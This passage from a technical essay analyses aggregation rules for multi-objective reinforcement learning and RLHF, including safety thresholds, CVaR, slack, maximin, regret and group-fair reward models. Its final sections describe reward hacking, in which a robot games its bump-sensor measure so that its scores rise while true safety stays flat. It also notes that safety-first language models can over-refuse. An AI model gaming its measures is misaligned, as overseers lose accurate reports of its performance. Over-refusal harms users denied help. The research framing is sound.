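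The risk is greater when the designer tests many policies and keeps one that passes. Take ten policies whose true safety is 93. Each has a 16% chance of measuring 95 or more, so if the errors are independent, there is an 82% chance that at least one passes. With the threshold at 98.3, that chance falls to about 4%. More test episodes also help if the error comes from chance variation between episodes: four times as many would halve both the error and the margin. They don't help with a sensor that always reads too high. (A threshold does remove the reward for pushing a faulty measure any further.)

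HC-RLHF builds the margin into training. It requires

mean cost + K × standard deviation of cost ≤ limit,

where K depends on the desired confidence, the batch size and the number of test prompts. Chittepu and colleagues enlarge K because training evaluates many candidate models on the same data, which makes it likely that one looks safe by luck. With 90% confidence, 4,000 test prompts and, say, 64 answers per batch, their formula gives K ≈ 0.69. In the earlier example of a risky and a bland answer, this K would cut the share of risky answers from 50% to about 22%. The standard deviation in the formula also gives the model a reason to avoid answers with unusually high costs.

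After training, HC-RLHF tests the model on held-out prompts. It returns the model only if an upper confidence bound on the average cost is within the limit, and otherwise reports that it found no solution. In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and an allowed failure rate of 10%, it returned no unsafe model. Thirty independent successes would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 9.5%. The test also assumes that the cost model's scores are correct and that users will send the same kinds of prompts as before.

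The margin didn't appear to reduce helpfulness. On 100 new prompts, GPT-4 judged HC-RLHF's answers more helpful than Safe RLHF's in 55 cases and less helpful in 30. A tighter constraint can't raise the best attainable reward, so this gain must come from something else, such as better training or a mismatch between GPT-4's judgements and the reward model.

A margin can also be too large. In the four-policy table, any margin up to 4.9 rules out P3, and the agent chooses P2. With a margin of 5, only P1 meets the threshold, so the robot hardly cleans. With a larger margin, no policy meets the threshold, and an agent using strict order also chooses P1. The designer should therefore base the margin on the size of the error and check that at least one useful policy can still meet the stricter threshold.

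### Good episodes that make up for bad ones

Under the average criterion, surplus in some episodes can also offset a very bad one. A policy that returns 99.4 for safety in nine episodes and 55.4 in the tenth averages 95, so it meets the threshold. If the bad episode lets the robot clean slightly more, this policy ranks above one that returns 95 every time. The per-episode criterion ranks the steady policy higher, because it scores 95 and the uneven policy scores 91.04.

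An average can also hide a language model's harmful answers. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) explains that the natural constraint would limit the cost of every possible answer, but that covering them all makes the problem hard to solve with neural networks. Researchers therefore relax it to a limit on the expected cost. If harmless answers have negative costs, they can then offset harmful ones, just as the bland answers offset the risky ones.

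To measure how uneven the costs are in practice, Tetteh and Fleming averaged the cost of the worst 10% of episodes, a measure called conditional value at risk (CVaR). They counted a policy as safe only if its CVaR was at most 25. A policy with no cost in 90 episodes and a cost of 100 in the other 10 has a mean of 10 but a CVaR of 100. The table gives some of their results. In the point-robot tasks, a robot has to get past hazards. HalfCheetah and Ant are walking robots that incur a cost of 1 for each step above a speed limit. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) builds the cost limit into each policy update. Tetteh and Fleming adapted OQ-SAC to penalise the worst predicted costs.

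| Task | Method | Return | Mean cost | Worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
| PointPush1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 0.0 | 8 | 76 |
| Ant | SAC-Lagrangian | 2,909 | 2.9 | 6.1 |
| HalfCheetah | SAC-Lagrangian | 3,255 | 308 | 597 |
| HalfCheetah | OQ-SAC | 2,868 | 0 | 0 |

On PointGoal1, CPO met the average limit, but its worst episodes had costs more than five times the limit. On PointPush1, the mean cost was only 8, but nearly all of it came from the worst tenth of episodes. Costs can't be negative, so the average of the worst tenth can't exceed ten times the mean. With a limit of 25, a mean of 2.5 or less would therefore guarantee that the worst tenth averaged no more than the limit, but achieving it might make the agent far more cautious than necessary.

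The direct remedy is to constrain single episodes or the worst ones. Tetteh and Fleming tried four approaches in 38 training runs on two navigation tasks. The first gives the agent a running balance of its episode budget, which starts at 1 and falls by cost/25 at every step. Once the balance is negative, a penalty replaces the reward. The second raises the multiplier according to the CVaR of recent episodes. The third penalises high predicted costs in particular states, and the fourth switches the agent from seeking reward to avoiding violations in states that look unsafe.

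None of them worked. As the constraints got tighter on PointGoal1, the return fell towards zero while the worst-tenth cost stayed above about 130. A robot that stood still, clear of the hazards, would presumably have earned about the same return at a lower cost, so the failure is probably due in part to training. It remains unknown whether any policy on these tasks can earn a high return while keeping the worst-tenth cost at a safe level.

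Results were better on the four locomotion tasks. OQ-SAC kept the worst-tenth cost within 25 in every run on three of them, and in four of five runs on the other. The tail measure wasn't essential, because a version that penalised only the mean cost was also safe in every run on both tasks where Tetteh and Fleming tried it. Ordinary Lagrangian methods with a lower internal limit also produced safe policies, although they ran that comparison only once.

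They suggest that the difference lies in whether episodes that are both safe and successful are common. On the locomotion task HalfCheetah, every OQ-SAC episode in one test was safe, with a median return of 2,931. On the navigation task PointButton1, only 7% of the test episodes were safe and earned a high return. Such episodes were common only in locomotion, so some other difference between the two kinds of task could explain the result. Before choosing a limit on the worst episodes, a designer can still easily check how many episodes already meet it and what return they earn.

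### Slack that adds up

When designers use slack instead of a fixed threshold and apply it to each action, small losses can add up, as they could with the tolerance of Skalse and colleagues. Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, wanted to keep the total loss on an objective within a slack of δ. Their algorithm filters actions one state at a time, so they needed to know how much local slack η to allow each choice.

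The worst case is a policy that gives up the full η at every step. A loss t steps away counts for γ^t × η, so the total is at most

η + γη + γ²η + … = η/(1 − γ).

Setting this equal to the total slack δ gives a local slack of η = (1 − γ)δ, where γ is the discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.99, a local slack of 10 can lead to a total loss of 1,000, and a designer willing to lose 10 in total can allow only 0.1 per action. If the best safety return is 100, a local slack of 1 is enough for the robot to lose all of it. Each step looks harmless, but the agent has a reason to use the slack every time because doing so can help with cleaning.

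Li and Czarnecki (2018) derive the same bound for a driving agent in *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They chose per-action slack because learned Q-values were too inaccurate for a fixed threshold. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) also applies a small slack ε to every action. Without discounting, the possible loss grows with the number of steps, so an ε of 0.1 over 1,000 steps allows a loss of up to 100.

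Following the bound can make the agent far too cautious. Suppose the total slack is 10 and the robot faces only one real choice all day, a shortcut that reduces safety by 0.2 and saves hours of work. The local slack is 0.1, so the filter rejects the shortcut even though the total slack is 50 times that loss. Tercan and Prabhu think slacks that satisfy the bound are generally too tight to express what users want. Wray and colleagues regard the bound as a worst-case guarantee that designers can relax in practice.

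Later in 2015, Pineda, Wray and Zilberstein studied relaxing the bound. According to Tercan and Prabhu, the three found that ignoring it removes the guarantee but can still give a useful algorithm. Miura and colleagues cite the same paper for the result that filtering actions by local slack can give policies arbitrarily worse than the best one. For example, the filter rejects the shortcut however many hours it would save.

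The alternative is to limit the total loss directly. Pineda and colleagues do this by solving one constrained problem per objective, so each objective in turn narrows the set of whole policies instead of the set of actions. Miura and colleagues compared this total slack with local slack in simulated search and rescue, car racing and route planning for a hybrid car. In search and rescue, the results under local slack jumped as the slack grew, while total slack gave a gradual trade-off between rescue time and fuel. On one racetrack, local slack didn't give up any time for the other objectives, though this made little difference to the results.

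Total slack takes more computation. For a racetrack with about 75,000 states, the original method took 362 seconds, and a faster search by Miura and colleagues took 26 seconds. The original method solved none of the larger search-and-rescue problems within an hour. All these methods plan with a known model of the environment, which a learning agent usually lacks. Total slack also limits only the average loss. In the example with two routes, the average loss of 0.3 came from a loss of 1 on 30% of the trips.

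### A small reward for surplus

Another remedy is to give surplus some value, for example by adding κ times the safety surplus to the cleaning return. With κ = 0.1, P2 scores 50 + 0.1 × 4.9 = 50.49 and P3 scores 52, so the robot still gives up the surplus. With κ = 0.5, P2 scores 52.45, so the robot chooses P2. Its choice changes at κ ≈ 0.41, the same exchange rate between safety and cleaning as earlier.

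A "small" reward therefore has to be larger than the rate at which the agent can convert surplus into something else. The designer may not know that rate in advance, but a wide range of values can work. With no threshold on cleaning, the agent chooses P2 for any κ between 0.41 and 480, and P1 above 480. The range is wide because P1 gives up so much cleaning for its last 0.1 of safety. In a task where safety and cleaning trade off smoothly, each value of κ would lead to a slightly different policy, and the designer would again have to choose weights.

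Making surplus the last objective in the priority order avoids that choice but has little effect, because surplus would then matter only when policies tie on every other objective, which rarely happens with continuous returns.

A designer who rewards surplus safety still needs a margin, because the agent will again trade safety down to the threshold if cleaning earns more reward than expected. The criterion is also still an average, so good episodes can make up for bad ones. Rewarding the surplus is most useful when more safety is always valuable and the threshold is the least the owner will accept.

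### When surplus should be free

Sometimes a threshold marks "enough", as it did for the hungry ass of Gábor and colleagues, and its purpose is then to let the agent give up any surplus for other rewards. If a cleaning robot needs 10% of its battery to get back to its charger and will recharge fully there, arriving with 30% left is no better than arriving with less, and the robot should have used the extra charge to clean.

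An agent can also trade surplus performance on its main task for safety. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein give an agent slack on its assigned task, which it can use to avoid side effects missing from its model of the world. The agent learns a penalty for these side effects from feedback, and this approach reduced them in tests on three problems. An agent required to perform the task as well as possible could avoid side effects only when doing so did not reduce its task performance.

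Language models can be safer than a threshold requires. Chittepu and colleagues note that models which put safety first may become overly conservative and refuse to respond. A model that refused every request would do very well on harmlessness but be useless. If a limit on harm correctly separates acceptable answers from harmful ones, a model should be as helpful as it can within that limit. Rewarding it for extra harmlessness would push it back towards refusing.

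A designer can test whether a threshold is of this kind by asking whether the owner would accept a policy exactly at the threshold in exchange for a trivial gain elsewhere. If 95 is enough, P3 is the right choice, and the margin that selects P2 wastes 2 units of cleaning. If the owner hesitates, the threshold is too low or safety above it has some value. Even a threshold that passes this test needs a margin when the measurements are noisy. It also has to apply to the right period, because the ass can't make up for a month without food by eating double the next.

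## Maximising the minimum when one objective is hard to improve

Maximin needs no thresholds, and it is a good way to protect a neglected objective that the agent can improve. It can work badly when the agent can hardly affect the lowest-scoring objective. The agent may then ruin the other objectives for a tiny gain on the hard one, the rule may stop separating good policies from bad ones, or training may run for thousands of episodes without a single reward. In each case the owner sees a robot doing badly at jobs it should find easy, but the causes and remedies differ.

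### Sacrifice, indifference and a missing signal

Suppose one policy returns (90, 80, 5.0) on three objectives and another returns (6, 6, 5.1). Maximin picks the second because its lowest return is 5.1, compared with 5.0 for the first. The agent gives up 84 units of the first objective and 74 of the second to gain 0.1 units of the third. This sacrifice resembles what happened under the strict priority order, when the robot spent its whole battery on safety checks. Maximin in effect prioritises the objective that is hardest to improve, at least until another objective falls to the same level.

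If no policy can raise the third objective above 5, maximin gives the return vectors (5, 5, 5) and (90, 80, 5) the same score, even though the second Pareto-dominates the first. The 5 acts as a threshold that the designer never chose, and returns above it on the easier objectives add nothing to the score. Once all three objectives reach 5, no change in behaviour can raise the score, so how far the other two end up above 5 is left to chance.

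The third failure is a missing learning signal. Suppose an episode's reward is the minimum of three independent pass/fail results, with chances of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.001. The minimum is 1 only if the agent passes all three, which happens with probability

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.00025,

or once in 4,000 episodes. The agent needs about 12,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing even one reward. If it finds a way to pass the first test every time, its chance of a reward doubles, so the rule ranks the change correctly. But it would take about 48,000 episodes with each policy before the expected difference was twice its standard error. The first test's own results would reveal the improvement within a dozen episodes.

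More training can eventually supply a missing signal, but it can't fix sacrifice or indifference, because the rule itself causes them. The choice of criterion can also change which failure occurs. Under the average criterion, the lowest pass rate in this example is 0.001 whether the agent passes the first test half the time or always, so the rule is indifferent between the two.

Park and colleagues observed the missing signal in a small maze called Four-Room. They put one item of type 1 near one exit and three items of type 2 near another, and gave the agent a reward of 1 on the matching objective for each item it collected. They compared Q-learning on the minimum, Q-learning on the average reward, and their own method, which adjusts the weights of a weighted sum during training.

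| Method | Type 1 (best 1) | Type 2 (best 3) | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning on the minimum | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Q-learning on the average | 0.76 | 2.56 | 0.76 |
| Adjusted weights | 0.96 | 2.88 | 0.96 |

Of the three methods, the one trained directly on the minimum achieved the worst minimum. Park and colleagues explain that if all value estimates start at zero, the minimum stays at zero until the agent happens to collect both types of item, which is rare early on. Their own method avoids this problem because a weighted sum gives the agent some reward for every item. The difference in criteria can't explain the result, because collecting everything is optimal for all three methods.

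Also in Four-Room, type 1 can't exceed 1, so maximin gives the same score to a policy that collects one item of each type and a policy that collects all four. Since maximin gives no credit for the extra type 2 items, the 2.88 must come from the way the method trains.

### Why the objectives end up equal

Maximin solutions often give several objectives the same return. Park and colleagues refer to this as the equaliser rule. If one objective is strictly the lowest and the agent can raise it by giving up a little of another, the trade raises the minimum. The agent keeps trading until the lowest objective catches up with the next. (This assumes that the agent can trade in small amounts, which may require it to mix actions at random.)

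A designer may want equal returns across objectives. In a second experiment, Park and colleagues trained a traffic-light controller with one objective for each of four directions, based on the waiting time of its cars. More cars came from the north and south than from the east and west. With their method, the lowest return among the four directions was −1,455, compared with −2,397 for training on the average, and the standard deviation across directions fell from 937 to 175. The method weighted north and south at 0.43 and 0.30, and east and west at 0.15 and 0.12. All four objectives used the same unit, and longer green lights could improve any of them.

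The result is worse when the lowest objective is expensive to raise. Suppose each unit of a hard objective costs c units of an easy one, so that

easy = 100 − c × hard.

The maximin policy makes the two objectives equal, at 100/(1 + c), so the agent gets less of the easy objective as the hard one becomes harder to improve. Both get 50 when c = 1, 5 when c = 19, and 1 when c = 99. With c = 19, the agent could have had 4 units of the hard objective and 24 of the easy one, but maximin gives up 19 of those 24 for one more unit of the hard objective.

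If the hard objective has a ceiling below the point where the two objectives are equal, giving up more of the easy objective after reaching that ceiling does not raise the minimum. With c = 19 and a ceiling of 3, the agent can reach the ceiling and still keep 43 units of the easy objective. Maximin gives that policy the same score as any other that reaches the ceiling and keeps at least 3 units of the easy objective. A designer can therefore expect maximin to sacrifice the easy objective when the hard one is difficult to raise, but to provide no incentive to keep or give up the surplus once the hard one has hit its ceiling.

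### Leximin with near-ties

Leximin cures indifference, because (90, 80, 5) ties with (5, 5, 5) on the lowest value but wins on the second-lowest.

Leximin can still sacrifice large gains on the other objectives for a tiny gain on the hard one. It ranks the sorted list (5.1, 6, 6) above (5.0, 80, 90) because it compares the lowest scores first, and 5.1 is higher than 5.0. The 80 and 90 don't affect the ranking. The result would be the same if the hard objective's advantage were 0.0001.

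Leximin resolves the indifference only when the lowest values tie exactly, and noisy estimates break exact ties. Suppose an agent estimates all the returns of (5, 5, 5) and (90, 80, 5) with small, independent errors of the same size. Four of the estimates are then near 5, three from the bad policy and one from the good policy. Leximin picks the bad policy whenever the good policy's estimate is the lowest of the four, which happens a quarter of the time. Treating lowest values within 0.2 of each other as tied would help, and would also avoid sacrificing 158 units for 0.1. The designer would then have to choose the tolerance, which raises the same difficulties as it does for strict lexicographic order.

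Leximin helps more when results are pass/fail. Sorting a list of zeros and ones puts the failures first, so the list with fewer failures always ranks higher, and leximin is equivalent to counting passes. An agent that passes the two easy tests and fails the hard one ranks above an agent that fails all three. If the designer uses the number of passes as the reward, the agent receives some reward in three-quarters of its episodes instead of one in 4,000. But the average of that reward is an equal-weight sum of the pass rates, which no longer protects the hard objective.

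### Scoring objectives against their best attainable values

A return of 5.0 looks terrible beside 90 and 80, but if the most any policy can achieve on that objective is 5.1, it is nearly perfect. The designer can build this into the rule by dividing each return by its best attainable value and then applying maximin. Another option is to subtract each return from its best value, which gives the regret, and to pick the policy whose largest regret is smallest. With best values of (100, 100, 5.1), both versions reverse the earlier choice:

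| Returns | Fractions of best | Lowest fraction | Regrets | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 6, 5.1) | (0.06, 0.06, 1) | 0.06 | (94, 94, 0) | 94 |
| (90, 80, 5.0) | (0.90, 0.80, 0.98) | 0.80 | (10, 20, 0.1) | 20 |

Changing an objective's units can also make the two versions disagree, because it changes the regret but not the fraction. Adding a constant to every return can do the same, since it affects only the fraction.

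A designer might try to avoid both problems by rescaling each objective so that its starting level is 0 and its best level is 1. But maximin can then again sacrifice large returns on the other objectives for a tiny gain on the one that is hard to improve. If the starting levels are (0, 0, 5.0), rescaling stretches the third objective's narrow range, 5.0 to 5.1, so that 5.0 counts as no progress and 5.1 as complete success. The policy with returns of (90, 80, 5.0) scores 0 and the policy with returns of (6, 6, 5.1) scores 0.06, so maximin again picks the second.

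Scoring each objective against its best achievable value also requires the designer to know that value. Training an agent on each objective alone can estimate it, but adds a training run per objective. If the run for the third objective stops at 2.5, the designer will treat 2.5 as perfect, and the main agent will have no incentive to exceed it. An overestimate does less damage in this example, because the same policy is chosen for any assumed best between 5.1 and about 83. With more policies to choose from, a smaller error could change the choice.

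A more serious drawback is that an objective with a low ceiling counts as satisfied once it nears that ceiling. If the third objective is safety and the owner needs at least 20, a return of 5.0 is unacceptable, however close it is to the best attainable. No aggregation rule can produce a safer policy than the best one available, but a designer who sees only a score of 0.98 may not realise that the robot needs better brakes. The designer should check the raw return against a separate requirement and not deploy the robot if the return falls short. Building such requirements into the rule is harder. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists the unsolved problem of reconciling averages, max-min fairness and regret minimisation with hard safety constraints.

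### Adversaries that choose the training tasks

Researchers have tested regret longest in unsupervised environment design, where a program called the teacher generates levels, such as mazes, and an agent called the student learns to solve them. If the teacher earns reward whenever the student does badly, the student is maximising its lowest return across levels, with each level as an objective. The teacher then does best by building a maze with no route to the exit. Every policy scores zero there, so the student's minimum is zero whatever it learns on other levels, and it learns nothing from that maze.

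Researchers therefore reward the teacher for the student's regret. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) defines the regret of a policy π on a level θ as

Regret(π, θ) = U(π*_θ, θ) − U(π, θ),

where U is the expected discounted return and π*_θ is the best policy for that level. In an impossible maze, both terms are zero, so the teacher earns nothing by building one. If the rewards meet certain conditions and both sides reach an equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing its own behaviour alone, the student can solve every solvable level. Training may not reach such an equilibrium.

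Computing regret requires the best attainable return on every level, which the teacher doesn't know. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) introduced an early solution, Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design (PAIRED). PAIRED trains a second agent, the antagonist, on the same levels and estimates regret as the gap between its return and the student's. The teacher and the antagonist are both trained to widen this gap, so the teacher is rewarded for building levels that the antagonist can solve but the student finds hard. If neither agent can solve a level, the estimate is zero even when a solution exists. An important but very difficult task can therefore drop out of training as if it were impossible.

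Later methods use other estimates. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) describes two common ones, positive value loss and maximum Monte Carlo, and reports that both correlate poorly with how much a student can learn from a level. It instead uses learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the student's success rate. Learnability is highest, at 0.25, when the student succeeds half the time, and zero when it always or never succeeds.

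Learnability addresses the missing signal by directing training to tasks that the student sometimes solves and sometimes fails. But a task it solves once in 1,000 attempts gets about 1/250 of the score of a task it solves half the time. That is sensible if the easier tasks prepare the student for the harder one, but the student may never learn to pass an essential safety test that has no easier steps leading to it.

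Regret can also get stuck above zero. Suppose two mazes look identical at the start, but the exit is on the left in one and on the right in the other. Each maze has a policy that always succeeds, but a single policy that can't tell them apart can't succeed more than half the time in both. At best, its regret is 0.5 in each, and training can't lower both. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses the term "irreducible regret" for the part that no policy can remove. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) points out that regret then no longer indicates how much the agent could learn, so a teacher that maximises regret can keep choosing levels where the agent has nothing left to gain.

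Similarly, if a robot's safety and cleaning objectives each have a best possible score of 100 but need opposite behaviour, no policy scores close to 100 on both. Scoring each objective against its own best removes the effect of a low maximum, but it doesn't account for conflicts between objectives.

### Training on the worst group or task

Researchers also use maximin to stop a model from neglecting some groups in its training data. *Multi-Task GRPO* (Ramesh, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, which alternates between updating the model and updating a weight for each group. Groups with a higher loss, meaning larger errors, get more weight.

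This method goes wrong when a group has errors that no model can remove. Suppose 30% of the labels in group A are random mistakes, so even a perfect model has a measured error of 30% there, while the best possible error in group B is 2%. Once B's error is below 30%, A is the worst group and takes almost all the weight, even though the model has nothing left to learn from it. Reducing B's error from 29% to 2% wouldn't change the worst-group score. The regret remedy would subtract each group's unavoidable error first, but that requires estimating how many labels are wrong.

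Ramesh and colleagues studied a similar concentration of weight in language models. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters using group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model writes several answers to each question and training makes the answers that beat the group's average more likely. The tasks were the arithmetic game Countdown, Zebra logic puzzles, and ARC, which involves inferring a rule from examples. When they strictly maximised the worst task's reward, nearly all the weight went to whichever task was currently worst. Countdown got almost none after the early steps, and Ramesh and colleagues conclude that the tasks that aren't worst end up undertrained.

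GRPO can also lose its learning signal. If the answers to a question are all wrong or all right, none beats the average, and the question has no effect on the model. With eight answers per question and a success rate of 0.001, about 99.2% of questions would have no effect, so giving the task more weight would help little. In the experiments, this problem was much more common for ARC than for Zebra, so ARC had less influence on the model than its weight was meant to give it. Ramesh and colleagues fixed this by drawing extra questions until each task had its intended share of useful ones.

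To stop the weight from collapsing onto one task, they scored each task by

recent improvement + λ × reward,

and raised the weights of tasks with low scores. A high λ brings the method closer to strict maximin. With three tasks, the lowest accuracy was at least 6 percentage points higher than with any of the four methods they compared, and the average accuracy also rose. With nine tasks and λ = 1.2, the lowest accuracy was 46.3%, which was 16 points above ordinary GRPO and 6 points above DAPO, a version that discards uninformative questions. Raising λ improved the lowest accuracy but reduced the average. At low values of λ, the model did worse than DAPO on the easy tasks and better on the hard ones, so there was some levelling down.

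This remedy is better suited to tasks that improve slowly than to tasks that have reached a ceiling. A task stuck at its ceiling has a low reward and no recent improvement, so the formula gives it more weight. The questions in these experiments had verifiable answers, so they lacked the kind of unavoidable error found in group A.

### Groups of people as objectives

Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually trains one reward model on everyone's judgements, which can leave a minority with little influence. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) found that when two groups were the same size, a single reward model predicted the first group's judgements with 67% accuracy and the second's with 70%. When the first group was ten times larger, accuracy for the second fell to 42%, which is worse than guessing.

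MaxMin-RLHF learns a separate reward model for each group. It assigns each user to the reward model that best predicts that user's choices, retrains each model on the users assigned to it, and repeats until the groups stop changing. It then trains the language model, updating it at each step in favour of the group with the lowest expected reward.

Chakraborty and colleagues tested this on a model with 7 billion parameters and three pairs of groups, with GPT-4 simulating the users. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's. "Single" means one reward model was used, and the ratio given is that of group A to group B in its data. The averages count the two groups equally.

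| Pair | Method | Group A | Group B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Single, 10:1 | 55.1 | 45.1 | 50.1 |
| 1 | Single, 1:1 | 56.0 | 52.0 | 54.0 |
| 1 | MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5 | 60.0 | 58.8 |
| 2 | Single, 10:1 | 54.0 | 46.0 | 50.0 |
| 2 | Single, 1:1 | 53.7 | 54.0 | 53.9 |
| 2 | MaxMin-RLHF | 54.5 | 56.0 | 55.3 |
| 3 | Single, 10:1 | 56.0 | 45.0 | 50.5 |
| 3 | Single, 1:1 | 55.9 | 52.6 | 54.2 |
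| 3 | MaxMin-RLHF | 57.8 | 55.6 | 56.7 |

MaxMin-RLHF raised both the lowest figure and the average for every pair, so there is no sign that it sacrificed one for the other. This may be because neither group was hard to please, which is the easy case for maximin. The test used only 50 prompts. With 50 independent comparisons, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points, so group B's gains of 10 to 15 points over the 10:1 models are more convincing than the smaller gains over the 1:1 models.

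Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, tested much smaller minority groups. MaxMin-RLHF learns each group's reward model from that group's data alone, and the bound on the model's error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of data points. At a fixed dataset size, the bound for a group that supplies 1% of the data is about 4.5 times as large as for one that supplies 20%. SharedRep-RLHF instead uses everyone's data to learn what the groups have in common, then adds a small part specific to each group. The table gives the minority's average score on two tasks, writing film reviews and solving school maths problems.

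| Minority share | Reviews: MaxMin | Reviews: SharedRep | Maths: MaxMin | Maths: SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

SharedRep-RLHF did better than MaxMin-RLHF on reviews at every minority share, but worse on maths once the minority reached 15%. MaxMin-RLHF's maths scores also fell as the minority share rose from 1% to 5%, where extra data should have helped, so results may vary a lot between training runs. These scores don't measure how much either method harmed the majority.

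When Mukherjee and colleagues gave maximin the true scores instead of learned ones, the minority got 0.808 on reviews and 0.415 on maths. Most of the shortfall therefore comes from poor estimates of what the minority wants, and the maximin rule is sound here. Maximising the lowest of several estimates also encourages the agent to exploit errors in them. Identifying the worst-off group takes extra data. Mukherjee and colleagues' bound on the amount grows roughly as 1/Δ⁴, where Δ measures how clearly that group differs from the others, so halving Δ raises the bound about 16-fold.

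A designer may want to protect low scores and also give one group extra weight. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) considers this for the problem of choosing whose feedback to collect on a limited budget. Its rule has a weight for each group and a parameter that controls how strongly low scores count. In one example, when that parameter is close enough to the maximin extreme, the weights no longer change the best choice.

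The choice of aggregation rule sometimes makes no visible difference. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, Williams (2024) trained separate preference models for 12 principles, such as factuality and empathy, and combined their scores in seven ways, including the minimum and a weighted sum. When GPT-4 compared the resulting models, the differences between the rules were within noise. Some of the principles were strongly correlated, so improving one may have improved others. GPT-4 also judged overall quality, which could hide a loss on a single principle. This result is good evidence that maximin can be harmless when objectives rise together, but we can learn little from it about objectives that conflict.

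### Harsanyi's objection and two replies

Economists and philosophers argued about whether to sacrifice large gains for small improvements to the worst off long before anyone trained an agent with maximin. In 1975, the economist John Harsanyi imagined a society that could use its spare resources either to teach advanced mathematics to an exceptionally talented person or to give a severely disabled person training that would bring only a trivial improvement. Maximin requires the second option, however much the talented person would gain from the first. Harsanyi argued that people who had an equal chance of being anyone in society would choose the arrangement with the highest average utility.

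Rawls replied that maximin was a principle for the basic institutions of a society, not for small-scale choices like this. He also thought that the prospects of different groups in a just society would tend to rise together, so huge losses to one group for tiny gains to another would be rare. In his view, maximin made most sense when people couldn't estimate probabilities, cared little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, and faced some outcomes they couldn't accept. A designer can check whether these conditions hold for a set of rewards. They may hold for a robot that must never fall below a certain level of safety, but not for one that could gain 158 units of other objectives by giving up 0.1 units of its lowest.

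Harsanyi's argument adds up numbers that represent people's choices between gambles. Sen pointed out that these numbers needn't measure how well off anyone is, so their sum may not be total wellbeing. Sen also showed that maximising total wellbeing can be bad for people whose wellbeing is hard to improve. If a disabled person gets half as much wellbeing as somebody else from any given income, maximising the total means giving the disabled person less income, even though they would already be worse off than the other person if the income were split equally.

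## Optimising the lowest score when the scores are imperfect measures

Maximin protects the worst-off objective only if the agent can tell which objective that is. In practice the agent receives proxy rewards, which are measurable stand-ins for what the designer wants. A robot's safety reward might count the bumps its sensors record, and a language model's honesty reward might be another model's rating. By Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop tracking its target once somebody optimises it. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that training pushes a model towards outputs that the proxy overrates, because high scores are easier to get with those outputs.

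Any aggregation rule can fail when its measures are inaccurate. Maximising the minimum puts all the optimisation pressure on whichever measure has the lowest score, whether or not that score is accurate.

### Raising the reading instead of the value

Suppose a robot has three objectives with true values of 8, 8 and 3, where the 3 is for safety, and the measures start out accurate. The robot can spend one unit of effort to add 1 to both an objective's true value and its measure. It can instead spend the unit on a trick that adds 4 to the measure alone, such as bumping into furniture only with the side that has no sensor.

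One unit of honest effort on safety raises the measured minimum from 3 to 4. One unit spent on the trick raises it from 3 to 7 but leaves true safety at 3, so a robot that maximises the measured minimum chooses the trick. After another quarter of a unit, all three measures are at 8, and the robot has to raise all of them to raise the minimum further. If the other two measures have similar flaws, it games them as well. After 10 units of effort in total, all three measures are at about 19.7, and the true values are still (8, 8, 3). Ten units of honest effort would have brought all three true values to about 9.7.

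To the designer, the robot would appear to fix its worst objective first and then improve all three evenly, as maximin should make it do. Better training would make the robot better at gaming the measures, because the policy that games them ranks first under maximin.

Objectives that are hard to improve are especially vulnerable to gaming. If raising safety by one point takes 20 units of effort, real improvement adds 0.05 points to the score per unit, and a crude exploit that adds 0.1 per unit raises the score twice as fast. Such an objective often has the lowest score, so maximin tends to concentrate effort where real improvement is slowest.

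### Mistaking the noisiest objective for the worst

Random errors cause trouble even when nobody is gaming anything. Suppose K objectives all have a true value of 0, and each measure has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The lowest reading is then below 0 on average, and it falls as K grows:

| Number of objectives | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected lowest reading | −0.56 | −0.85 | −1.16 | −1.54 |

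This bias is largest for balanced policies, which have many objectives close to the minimum, so it can change how policies rank. Suppose one policy returns 50 on all ten objectives, and another returns 90 on nine and 49 on the tenth. The balanced policy has the higher true minimum, but its lowest reading averages about 48.5, compared with 49 for the lopsided one. The lopsided policy ranks higher in about two-thirds of such comparisons.

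Errors also differ in size between objectives. If ten objectives are equally good and one has an error three times as large as the others, that one has the lowest measured score about 31% of the time, four times as often as any other. The agent then spends extra effort on an objective that needs no more help than the rest. Safety may well be the noisiest objective, because accidents are rare and a few of them can change the estimate a lot. The extra effort spent on it can then be mistaken for sensible caution.

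In these cases the rule is sound and the problem is in the estimates, so more data helps. Averaging 100 independent readings per objective would shrink the bias for ten objectives from −1.54 to about −0.15. Extra readings help most on the noisiest objective, but they can't reveal how the robot exploits the bump sensor.

### Does balancing many objectives weaken Goodhart's law?

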